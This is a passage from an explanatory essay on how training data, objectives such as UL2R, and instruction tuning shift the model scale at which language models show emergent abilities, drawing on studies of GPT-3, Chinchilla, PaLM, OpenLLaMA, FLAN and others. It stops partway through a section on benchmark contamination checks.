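# How better data, training objectives and instruction tuning lower the scale at which language models gain abilities

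## What an emergence threshold is and what it means for one to move

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the preceding text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. The pretraining loss is the average error in these predictions. Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D*, and the training compute *C*, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process every token, *C* ≈ 6*ND*. Training such a model with 13 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (13·10⁹) × (300·10⁹), or 2.3·10²² FLOP.

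Pretraining loss falls smoothly as scale grows, following formulas called scaling laws, but scores on particular tasks do not always improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than guessing and large models do much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The emergence threshold is the scale at which a model family's score on a task first rises clearly above chance. A family here is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe, meaning everything about training except scale (data, objective, architecture and later fine-tuning).

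Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 is a standard example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 2,000 random additions and 2,000 random subtractions, with a few solved examples in the input (few-shot prompting), and counted only exactly correct answers. The eight models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives the addition scores as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Memorisation explains very little of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, and wrong answers often came from failing to carry a digit.

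Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion-parameter model, or about 2·10²² FLOP, but this is a judgement call. The model's score of 8% is clearly above chance, because a blind guess at a three-digit sum is almost never right. If the threshold required a model to usually add correctly, it would be at the 175-billion-parameter model instead. The whole catalogue depends on similar judgements. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 tasks by hand, reasoning that any fixed rule for "near-random" would be subjective too.

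### The threshold depends on the recipe

The same catalogue contains a second arithmetic threshold. Google's LaMDA models stay near zero on a similar arithmetic test until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, about five times GPT-3's threshold on either measure. The 29-billion LaMDA model and the 13-billion GPT-3 model used almost the same compute (2.30·10²² and 2.31·10²² FLOP), but only the GPT-3 model showed some ability to add. The GPT-3 model was smaller and was trained on more than twice as many tokens, but the two recipes differ in other ways as well, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. It does show that three-digit addition does not require the same amount of compute in every model.

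Wei and colleagues say as much: the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". They disclaim any attempt to show that a specific scale is required, and they name several routes by which a smaller model might get there:

- **Data.** Higher-quality training text may lower the threshold. Their example is PaLM 62B, which beats chance on 14 tasks where larger models do not.
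- **Architecture.** New designs may help, and so may details such as how a model splits numbers into digits.
- **Training objective.** Further training on a mixture of denoisers, which adds the filling-in of removed spans to ordinary next-token prediction, brought out several abilities in PaLM.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on tasks phrased as instructions first seemed to help only from 68 billion parameters up (the FLAN experiments), and other researchers then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion model.

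### Chinchilla and Gopher

One comparison from the same years looks at first like a clean case of a threshold moving. In 2021 DeepMind presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked whether Gopher's compute could have been spent better. They trained over 400 smaller models and fitted the final loss with the formula

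*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *E* is the error that no model could remove, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. With *C* ≈ 6*ND* held fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so each compute budget has a split between *N* and *D* that minimizes the total error. Hoffmann and colleagues found that *N* and *D* should grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget grows, which meant Gopher was about four times too large for its budget. They tested this prediction by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on about four times as much text.

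The result comes from MMLU, a four-option exam over 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The table uses the token and compute figures from Wei and colleagues and includes the next smaller model in each family. The Gopher scores come from Rae and colleagues (2021), *Scaling Language Models*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher family, second largest | 7.1 billion | 300 billion | 1.28·10²² | 29.5% |
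| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46·10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla family, second largest | 7.1 billion | 199 billion | 8.47·10²¹ | about 25% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63·10²³ | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and lost on four, with a quarter of the parameters. It used about 3% more training compute than Gopher, 5.63·10²³ FLOP (6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.34 trillion tokens). The scale needed for this performance therefore fell when measured in parameters but not when measured in compute. The distinction matters in practice because parameters drive the cost of running a model, while compute drives the cost of training it. GPT-3's curve doesn't show the difference, because every GPT-3 model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so parameters and compute rise together.

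Wei and colleagues use the pair when defining scale, to argue that no single number captures it. They suggest treating emergence as a function of several correlated variables, and also plot it against perplexity, a measure of prediction error on general text. They are right to leave the pair out of their later list of abilities that became available to smaller models, because the pair provides very little information about thresholds.

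Neither the Gopher nor the Chinchilla family has a model between 7.1 billion parameters and its largest member. If the 7.1-billion models count as near chance, Gopher's MMLU threshold lies between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla's between 7.1 and 70 billion. These ranges overlap, so both thresholds could be at 30 billion, and Gopher's could even be the lower of the two. Nobody trained a 70-billion model on Gopher's recipe, and such a model might well have passed the threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have only two comparable large runs and no tests at intermediate scales. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its mix of data sources, its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and its tokenizer, so the 7.6-point gap between their MMLU scores is not purely an effect of the split between parameters and text.

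Even the lower end of these ranges is uncertain. The smaller Gopher models score 25.7%, 27.3% and 29.5% at 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters, which looks more like a gradual rise than a flat line. A stricter reader could say that the Gopher family was already above chance at 7.1 billion.

An ability's threshold under the old recipe must be above any scale where that recipe still fails, so a new recipe has certainly lowered the threshold only if it succeeds at or below such a scale. Chinchilla succeeds at 70 billion parameters, but the largest known failure on Gopher's recipe is at 7.1 billion, so these results don't establish whether the threshold fell.

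Meta's LLaMA-13B outscores the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering. Wei and colleagues place GPT-3's rise on MMLU at the 175-billion model, which leaves the 13-billion GPT-3 model below the threshold. Here *a* and *b* are both 13 billion, so the threshold in parameters fell. Whether it also fell in compute is unclear, because LLaMA-13B was trained on more tokens than the 13-billion GPT-3 model, the largest known to fail, and so used more compute.

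### An observed threshold is an upper bound

The scale at which a model family's score first rises is sufficient under the conditions of the test, but it may be far larger than necessary. Published thresholds are therefore upper bounds on the scale an ability needs, and they depend on more than the training recipe.

The prompt also affects whether an ability appears to have emerged. Brown and colleagues report that the largest GPT-3 model scored 4.0% on four-digit addition with no solved examples in its input, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. The model was the same in all three tests, so someone who tested it only without examples could reasonably have concluded that the ability had not yet emerged.

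The scale at which an ability appears also depends partly on chance. A random seed fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, and a published scaling curve usually rests on one run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds at each size, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and then tested them on 40 digits. The smallest models always failed. With three or more layers (or, when they varied width instead, two or more attention heads per layer), the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common outcome, which is what a single run is likely to show, changed from failure to success only at a larger scale.

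These are toy models, and nobody can afford hundreds of training runs at the size of GPT-3. If large models behave similarly, though, one success proves that a scale can be enough, but a run can still fail by chance at that scale. The failures in the test above (*a*) would then be weaker evidence than the successes (*b*). A recipe might also appear to lower a threshold when it has only raised the odds of a good run at a size that was already sufficient.

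### Whether the jumps come from the metric

Finally, a threshold depends on the scoring rule, which some researchers think explains most apparent emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the fact that loss falls smoothly as models grow. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and scores a point only when all *L* tokens are right, its accuracy is roughly *p*^*L* (treating the tokens as independent, which they admit is false but close enough). If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 on a five-token answer, accuracy rises from 3% to 59%, which on a graph looks like an ability switching on. Over the same range, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

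They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The sharp rise in accuracy became a gradual improvement when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change to correct the answer. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models had accuracy above chance. They found that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and picking the right option, account for over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei labelled in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

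Berti and colleagues object that edit distance may reward answers for resembling the correct one more than for correct arithmetic. An answer of 2724 to a sum whose true value is 9724 is only one token away, but it is wrong by 7,000. They add that the smooth accuracy curves in the larger test use a logarithmic axis, which makes a jump from below 10% to nearly 100% look less abrupt. Both objections are fair, and the exact-match threshold is the one that matters to anyone who needs correct sums. But neither refutes the main point about arithmetic, which is that something improved steadily underneath the jump. A forecaster who tracked that improvement would have been less surprised.

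Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in accuracy, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that choosing an option is also a step function, because the probability a model gives the right option can rise long before it overtakes the others. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether performance on a multiple-choice exam still jumps when the probabilities are scored directly.

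Du and colleagues ran that test on MMLU. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and scored them repeatedly during training, using pretraining loss as the measure of scale. Accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The average probability on the correct option began rising at the same loss. The Brier score, a squared error over all the options, also began to fall sharply there. It had been falling slowly before that, but a Brier score can fall without the model getting better at the task. This is good evidence that the MMLU jump in their models is more than a scoring artefact. The test did not cover Gopher or Chinchilla, which Schaeffer and colleagues could not query.

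Zhao and colleagues provide more ambiguous support. They took a 0.5-billion-parameter model, reset its final layers with 80 different seeds, and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU-style questions. The runs fell into two groups, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous loss. But the lower group scored near 0%, far below guessing, because those models failed to produce valid answers, while the upper group's scores began at about 25%. The groups therefore differ mainly in their ability to handle the multiple-choice format, and at most partly in recovered knowledge.

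## How training data and the training objective move the threshold

PaLM is a family of three Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on 780 billion tokens. The 62-billion-parameter model scores above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion), do not. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, interpreting metaphors, solving logic-grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues list them among 42 tasks on which no model beat chance until PaLM.

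| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | The 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14·10²³ | near chance |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.54·10²³ | near chance |
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.90·10²³ | above chance |

Unlike the Chinchilla result, this one shows a lower threshold, because the larger models fail. Compared with GPT-3, PaLM 62B has 65% fewer parameters but used only 8% less compute. Google trained the smaller model on 2.6 times as much text, so part of the gain may come from a better balance between parameters and text, as in Chinchilla.

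LaMDA is the more informative comparison because it was trained on nearly as many tokens as PaLM 62B. Assuming LaMDA's failures were not just bad luck, its threshold on these tasks is above 5.54·10²³ FLOP. PaLM's is at most 2.90·10²³ FLOP, which is lower by a factor of at least 1.9.

The cause of the fall is much less clear. Wei and colleagues suggest PaLM's training text, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and its architecture, including the way it splits numbers into digits. They say nobody has tested these differences one at a time because the training runs would cost too much. Splitting digits can hardly help with metaphors. The data explanation is easiest to believe for the Persian questions, but even there the data was not enough by itself, because PaLM's 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text and still failed.

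### Changing only the data

OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models, offers a closer test of the effect of training data. Its two versions, V1 and V2, share an architecture, an optimiser and a training length of about a trillion tokens. The developers trained V1 on RedPajama, a public imitation of LLaMA's training text. For V2 they kept RedPajama's encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, books and Stack Exchange posts, and combined them with a different web collection and a large set of code.

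Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested both versions on MMLU, using checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during training). Losses on two different training corpora are not comparable, so they measured every checkpoint's loss *L* on the same held-out web text, from a collection called C4. They then fitted

accuracy = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

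where *B* is the flat score before the rise, *A* is the steepness of the rise, and *E* is the loss at which it starts. *E* was 2.318 for V2 and 2.226 for V1. The V2 models therefore begin to beat chance on MMLU while they are still slightly worse at predicting web text. V2 also rose first on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

Snell and colleagues conclude that V2's corpus is probably of higher quality. This is plausible, but the two versions also use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token even if the model is equally good. The gap between the two thresholds is only 0.09, so the difference in tokenizers could account for some of it. C4 may also resemble one corpus more than the other, which would lower that version's loss without making it any better at MMLU.

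The shift is also only in the loss at which the ability appears. The 3-billion-parameter models of both versions stayed at chance on MMLU throughout training, so the new corpus did not give the next smaller model the ability. These results don't show whether V2 needs less compute.

### A critical share of the training text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, controlled the data much more tightly. They invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the values are random, a model can learn them only by memorising them. They turned these facts into short biographies with varied wording, mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They tested each model by giving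 it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact completion as correct.

They repeated this with biographies making up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training text. At every share, small models learned almost nothing about the invented people, but accuracy rose quickly past 60% above a critical model size. This critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the text. This is the clearest demonstration that data can change the number of parameters at which a model gains an ability, because the architecture, the objective and the number of tokens stayed the same. The compute threshold fell too, since training a smaller model on the same number of tokens takes less compute.

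They also fixed the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share in smaller steps, averaging over three random seeds:

| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Guessing scores about 0.4%, so at a 20% share the model had learned essentially nothing. Accuracy was still near zero when Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model at that share for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The same sudden change appears in the loss on the biographies, so exact-match scoring isn't the cause.

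Their explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount of information, and training pushes it to use this capacity wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose biographies make up a share *r* of the text, and each fact comes up with frequency *p* within the biographies. Then:

1. A unit of capacity spent on facts lowers the total loss by *rp*. This return stays constant until the model has stored every fact, because all the facts are equally frequent.
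2. A unit spent on web text lowers the total loss by (1 − *r*)·*w*, where *w* is the improvement in predicting web text. The most useful patterns come first, so *w* shrinks as the model's capacity *M* grows.
3. In a small model *w* is large, so web text offers the better return on every unit and the facts get nothing.
4. At some capacity *w* has fallen to *rp*/(1 − *r*), and the two returns are equal. A larger model spends all of its additional capacity on facts until none are left to learn.

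A small change in the mix can therefore have a large effect. If the two returns are nearly equal, raising *r* slightly makes facts the better use of capacity, and the model goes from storing few or none of them to storing a great many. The same comparison explains why longer training did so little at a 20% share. The facts had appeared often enough in training, but the model's capacity was still better used on the rest of the data.

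The theory makes a numerical prediction as well. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as a power law with exponent α, like the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula, then for small shares the critical capacity is proportional to

(1/(*rp*))^(1/(α+1))

Gu and colleagues estimate α at about 0.283, which means that doubling a small share would cut the critical size by about 42%. They also tested the related prediction that how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it falls with model size as a power law with exponent α + 1, or 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which is reasonably close.

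One consequence is that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training data. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that was 20% biographies. With biographies of 1.28 million people, the model answered 0.4% of the questions about them correctly. Keeping fewer people made each remaining biography come up more often (a higher *p*). With 800,000 people, the model scored 1.2% on the questions about all 1.28 million, and with 720,000 it scored 39.8%. The model size, the amount of training and the share of biographies were the same in all three runs.

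These models are very small, and their training data is very uniform. In real text some facts are far more common than others, so a model would cross many thresholds one at a time, and its average score could rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly as a power law predicts, although the slope differed between families.

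The effect extends beyond memorisation. When examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers were mixed into the training data, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 distinct ones, far too few to cover the possible inputs. But in both experiments the added data closely matched the test, so the results show the effect of more relevant data and may not hold for data that is better in general.

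Simplifying the training text can also help small models. Models of 1 million to 165 million parameters pretrained on simplified language do about as well on tasks in that language as models six times larger pretrained on unrestricted text.

The capacity argument suggests one way PaLM's data could have mattered. If a language or type of text was just below its critical share in LaMDA's mix, a modest increase in that share could have raised performance on it above chance in a smaller model. Nobody has tested this for PaLM.

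### Changing the objective

PaLM's original objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, took trained PaLM models and continued training them for a short time on a mixture of denoisers, an objective known as UL2. They call this extra stage UL2R and the resulting models U-PaLM. For the largest model the mixture was:

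- **Continuing a text (50%).** The model sees the beginning of a passage and predicts the rest.
- **Filling short gaps (25%).** The model restores missing spans that average three tokens and make up about 15% of the passage.
- **Filling large gaps (25%).** The missing spans average 32 tokens, or cover up to half of the passage.

Training the 540-billion-parameter model on 1.3 billion extra tokens, all from PaLM's original training data, took about 0.16% more compute. For the 62-billion-parameter model, the increase was closer to 1%.

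Any extra training might improve a model a little, so the gain from UL2R's new objective should be compared with the gain from more next-token prediction. PaLM 540B averaged 63.8 on 26 language tasks after 329 billion tokens and 66.5 after 780 billion. Applying UL2R to the 329-billion-token checkpoint raised its average to 66.2, almost the final score, with less than half the compute. A few more steps of next-token prediction would therefore not have raised the average as much.

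Tay and colleagues compared U-PaLM with PaLM on 21 BIG-Bench tasks and name three on which U-PaLM's scores start to rise at 62 billion parameters, while PaLM's did so only at 540 billion: commonsense reasoning (CRASS), checking a claim against evidence (VitaminC), and identifying the odd metaphor in a set. Training the 62-billion U-PaLM took 2.99·10²³ FLOP in total, and training PaLM 540B took 2.53·10²⁴, about 8.5 times as much.

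Even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beats PaLM 540B on two spatial tasks, with about 1.5% of its compute. One task, Navigate, asks whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and the other asks which shape a set of drawing coordinates produces. The Navigate result is less impressive than it sounds, because the task's questions are yes-or-no and PaLM 540B scores only 55.3%. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) gives a more useful comparison, with other models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. Those models score close to chance on Navigate, while U-PaLM scores more than 10 points above chance.

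As with Gopher and Chinchilla, the extent of the shift is very uncertain because the model sizes are far apart. On the three named tasks, PaLM's threshold could be anywhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, and U-PaLM's anywhere between 8 and 62 billion. If the true values were 70 and 60 billion, the shift would be small. The factor of 8.5 is only the ratio between two neighbouring model sizes. There is better evidence that the thresholds fell at all, since U-PaLM succeeds at a size where PaLM fails, with only 1% more compute.

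The choice of tasks also favours U-PaLM. Tay and colleagues picked tasks on which PaLM was flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then jumped at 540 billion, along with some that even PaLM 540B could barely do. Some of PaLM's low scores at 62 billion will be partly bad luck, and on those tasks almost any retrained model would look better. But this selection effect is unlikely to explain all of U-PaLM's advantage. The tasks picked for a jump at 540 billion should include some where PaLM 540B was lucky, which would count against U-PaLM at that size, and U-PaLM still beats it on 19 of the 21 tasks.

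U-PaLM differs from PaLM in its attention as well as its training objective. In PaLM, each token can attend only to earlier tokens. U-PaLM lets input tokens attend to each other in both directions, so it can use the end of a question when processing the start. Tay and colleagues credit this change, together with the training on continuing a text, for the gains on the spatial tasks. They don't report a version with the new objective and the old attention, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

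This small amount of extra training on old text is unlikely to have taught the models many new facts. Tay and colleagues expected smaller gains on tasks that depend on knowledge, and both tasks on which U-PaLM 540B does worse than PaLM (ordering events and matching English proverbs) are of that kind. I think the evidence suggests that PaLM 62B already had most of what the three named tasks require, and that UL2R made it easier to use.

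### Word in Context

A flat curve can also make a change of objective look necessary when it isn't. The Word in Context test gives a model two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing scores 50%. Given one solved example, GPT-3 scored at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or next-token objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla later failed the test too.

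PaLM 540B then beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, as Wei and colleagues point out. Scores from partway through training, which Tay and colleagues report, show that its size was not enough by itself:

| Training tokens before UL2R | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| 329 billion | 53.8% | 58.0% |
| 780 billion | 59.1% | 62.2% |

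PaLM was still close to chance after 182 billion tokens, when it had used about 5.9·10²³ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-3's total. Its number of parameters didn't change after that, so the later rise came from more training. Much smaller models score poorly even after training on a lot of text. OpenLM Research lists scores between 47% and 51% for OpenLLaMA models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens.

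The change Brown and colleagues proposed was therefore unnecessary, but it probably would have helped. U-PaLM, which combines a denoising objective with attention in both directions, scores almost as well on Word in Context after 329 billion tokens as PaLM does after 780 billion.

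## Instruction tuning, and whether the model gains ability or test familiarity

U-PaLM came from a short extra stage of training on reused training text. Instruction tuning is also a short extra stage, but it trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, such as translating a sentence or judging whether a review is positive. The aim is a model that can follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

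A task's emergence threshold is easy to confuse with the scale at which a technique starts to help. Wei and colleagues catalogue both, because they also call a technique emergent if it has no effect or does harm until the model is large enough. If instruction tuning helps only very large models, it can't give a small model a new ability.

### The size at which tuning starts to help

The first evidence suggested that instruction tuning works only on very large models. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions and grouped them into 12 clusters by task type. They tuned Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on some clusters and tested it only on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no solved examples in either model's prompt.

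They then tuned LaMDA models of five sizes on about 40 tasks. On unseen types of task, tuning helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters and hurt those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. Tuning therefore began to help somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters, or between 7·10²¹ and 1.3·10²³ FLOP. They suggested that the 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

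Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) applied much the same method to a smaller model, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the input in both directions and another part writes the answer. Most of its pretraining consisted of filling in gaps in text. The tuned model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from types of task T0 had not trained on.

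Tuning also helped a 3-billion-parameter T5, which is smaller than the 8-billion LaMDA that tuning had hurt. This lowers the threshold in parameters, but perhaps not in compute. Wei and colleagues report that the 11-billion T5 used 3.3·10²² FLOP, which implies about 9·10²¹ for the 3-billion version, slightly more than the 8-billion LaMDA used. Sanh and colleagues write that T5's architecture and pretraining, and their own more varied prompts, might explain why their results differ from FLAN's.

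In 2022 Google expanded its instruction tuning to 1,836 tasks, with solved examples in some prompts and worked reasoning in some. According to Wei and Tay, tuning PaLM 540B this way took 0.2% as much compute as pretraining it. In *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) list MMLU scores before and after this tuning for T5 models they retuned themselves. The tuning data did not include MMLU.

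| Model | Parameters | MMLU before tuning | MMLU after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80 million | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| T5 | 250 million | 25.7% | 35.6% |
| T5 | 780 million | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 25.3% | 50.3% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 24.3% | 49.3% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3% | 73.5% |

Every model gained, although two points at 80 million parameters is weak evidence. The ten-point gain at 250 million is much stronger evidence. If all the T5 models trained on the same amount of text, the 250-million model used roughly 7.5·10²⁰ FLOP, about a ninth of what the 8-billion LaMDA used. Instruction tuning can therefore help at a far smaller scale than FLAN suggested, in both parameters and training compute.

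Instruction tuning also lowered the scale at which models beat chance on MMLU. PaLM 8B scored at about chance level before tuning and 49.3% after it, close to the untuned PaLM 62B. This is stronger evidence than any comparison between model families, because the pretrained model is the same in both tests. Untuned T5 models show no sign of emergence at any size up to 11 billion parameters, but after tuning, their scores rise steadily with model size.

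### Why the small FLAN models failed

The capacity explanation now looks doubtful. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned T5 models on random subsets of 1,800 tasks. Scores on unseen tasks kept improving up to the full set at every model size except the smallest. If 40 tasks had used up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,800 should have exceeded that of a 250-million-parameter T5, but its scores kept improving too.

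The original FLAN data was of some use to small models too. Longpre and colleagues used it to tune the 3-billion-parameter T5, which then scored 34.8% on MMLU with solved examples in the prompt, about ten points above chance. Tuning on the larger collection brought the same model to 52.4%. A small model also doesn't need T5's architecture to benefit from instruction tuning, since PaLM 8B reads from left to right, as LaMDA does.

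Differences between the tests probably explain some of the conflict. Wei, Bosma and colleagues removed whole clusters from the tuning data, including all question answering from memory. The later collection contains multiple-choice science questions, which resemble parts of MMLU. Tuning may therefore help a small model mostly on tasks close to its tuning data, and a large model on more distant tasks as well. Nobody has tested this directly by running the later recipe on the small LaMDA models with FLAN's strict separation of tuning and test tasks.

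### InstructGPT

Wei and colleagues give OpenAI's InstructGPT as another case of an ability moving to a smaller model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and trained it in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. They trained a second model to predict which of several answers human raters would prefer, using rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
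3. They trained the first model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same architecture. Tuning can therefore affect how useful people find a model more than a hundredfold difference in size does. This result is weak evidence about emergence thresholds, because raters compared two answers and did not test whether a model scored above chance on a particular task. Preferences and test scores can also move in opposite directions. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, until they mixed some ordinary pretraining back in.

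### Small models trained on worked solutions

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. According to Wei and colleagues, it first helped LaMDA on school mathematics problems at 68 billion parameters and 1.3·10²³ FLOP. Developers have since trained much smaller models to produce such steps.

R1-Distill 1.5B is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that it scores 84.9% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B scores 51.7% before tuning and 74.7% after Alibaba's own instruction tuning. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, the untuned Qwen2.5-Math scores 11.3% and R1-Distill scores 28.7%.

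These models have about 45 times fewer parameters than the LaMDA model at the threshold, but the saving in compute is far smaller. The earlier Qwen2 1.5B was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 6·10²² FLOP, half of LaMDA's figure. If its successors were trained on at least as much text, the compute needed fell by at most a factor of two. This estimate excludes the compute used to train R1, which produced the worked solutions.

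A model that solves half of the problems before tuning already has the ability, so tuning on the solutions improved an ability that pretraining had begun to develop. Qwen2.5-Math is a specialised mathematics model, and its pretraining data may have contained many worked solutions.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examine this possibility in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's kind of task during training. The term excludes training on the test questions themselves, and they don't regard the practice as cheating. For example, some developers put instruction data into pretraining, and others choose the mix of training text that gives the best benchmark scores.

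Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore split 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before and after November 2023. A base model is one that its developer presents as pretrained only, without later instruction tuning. They fitted accuracy *A* with the formula

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

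Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the pretraining compute, and *c* is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. The data for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the data for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, and the newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

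Heavy fine-tuning might hide real differences between the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly address this concern by creating a gap artificially. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals, which produced a gap like the one between newer and older models. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals removed it. The pattern isn't limited to newer and older models. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led mainly English ones by 9 and 12 points, and fine-tuning both groups removed that lead too.

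#### The test with reworded questions

Newer models might also lead because MMLU's questions and answers leaked into their training text. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed how they asked the questions.

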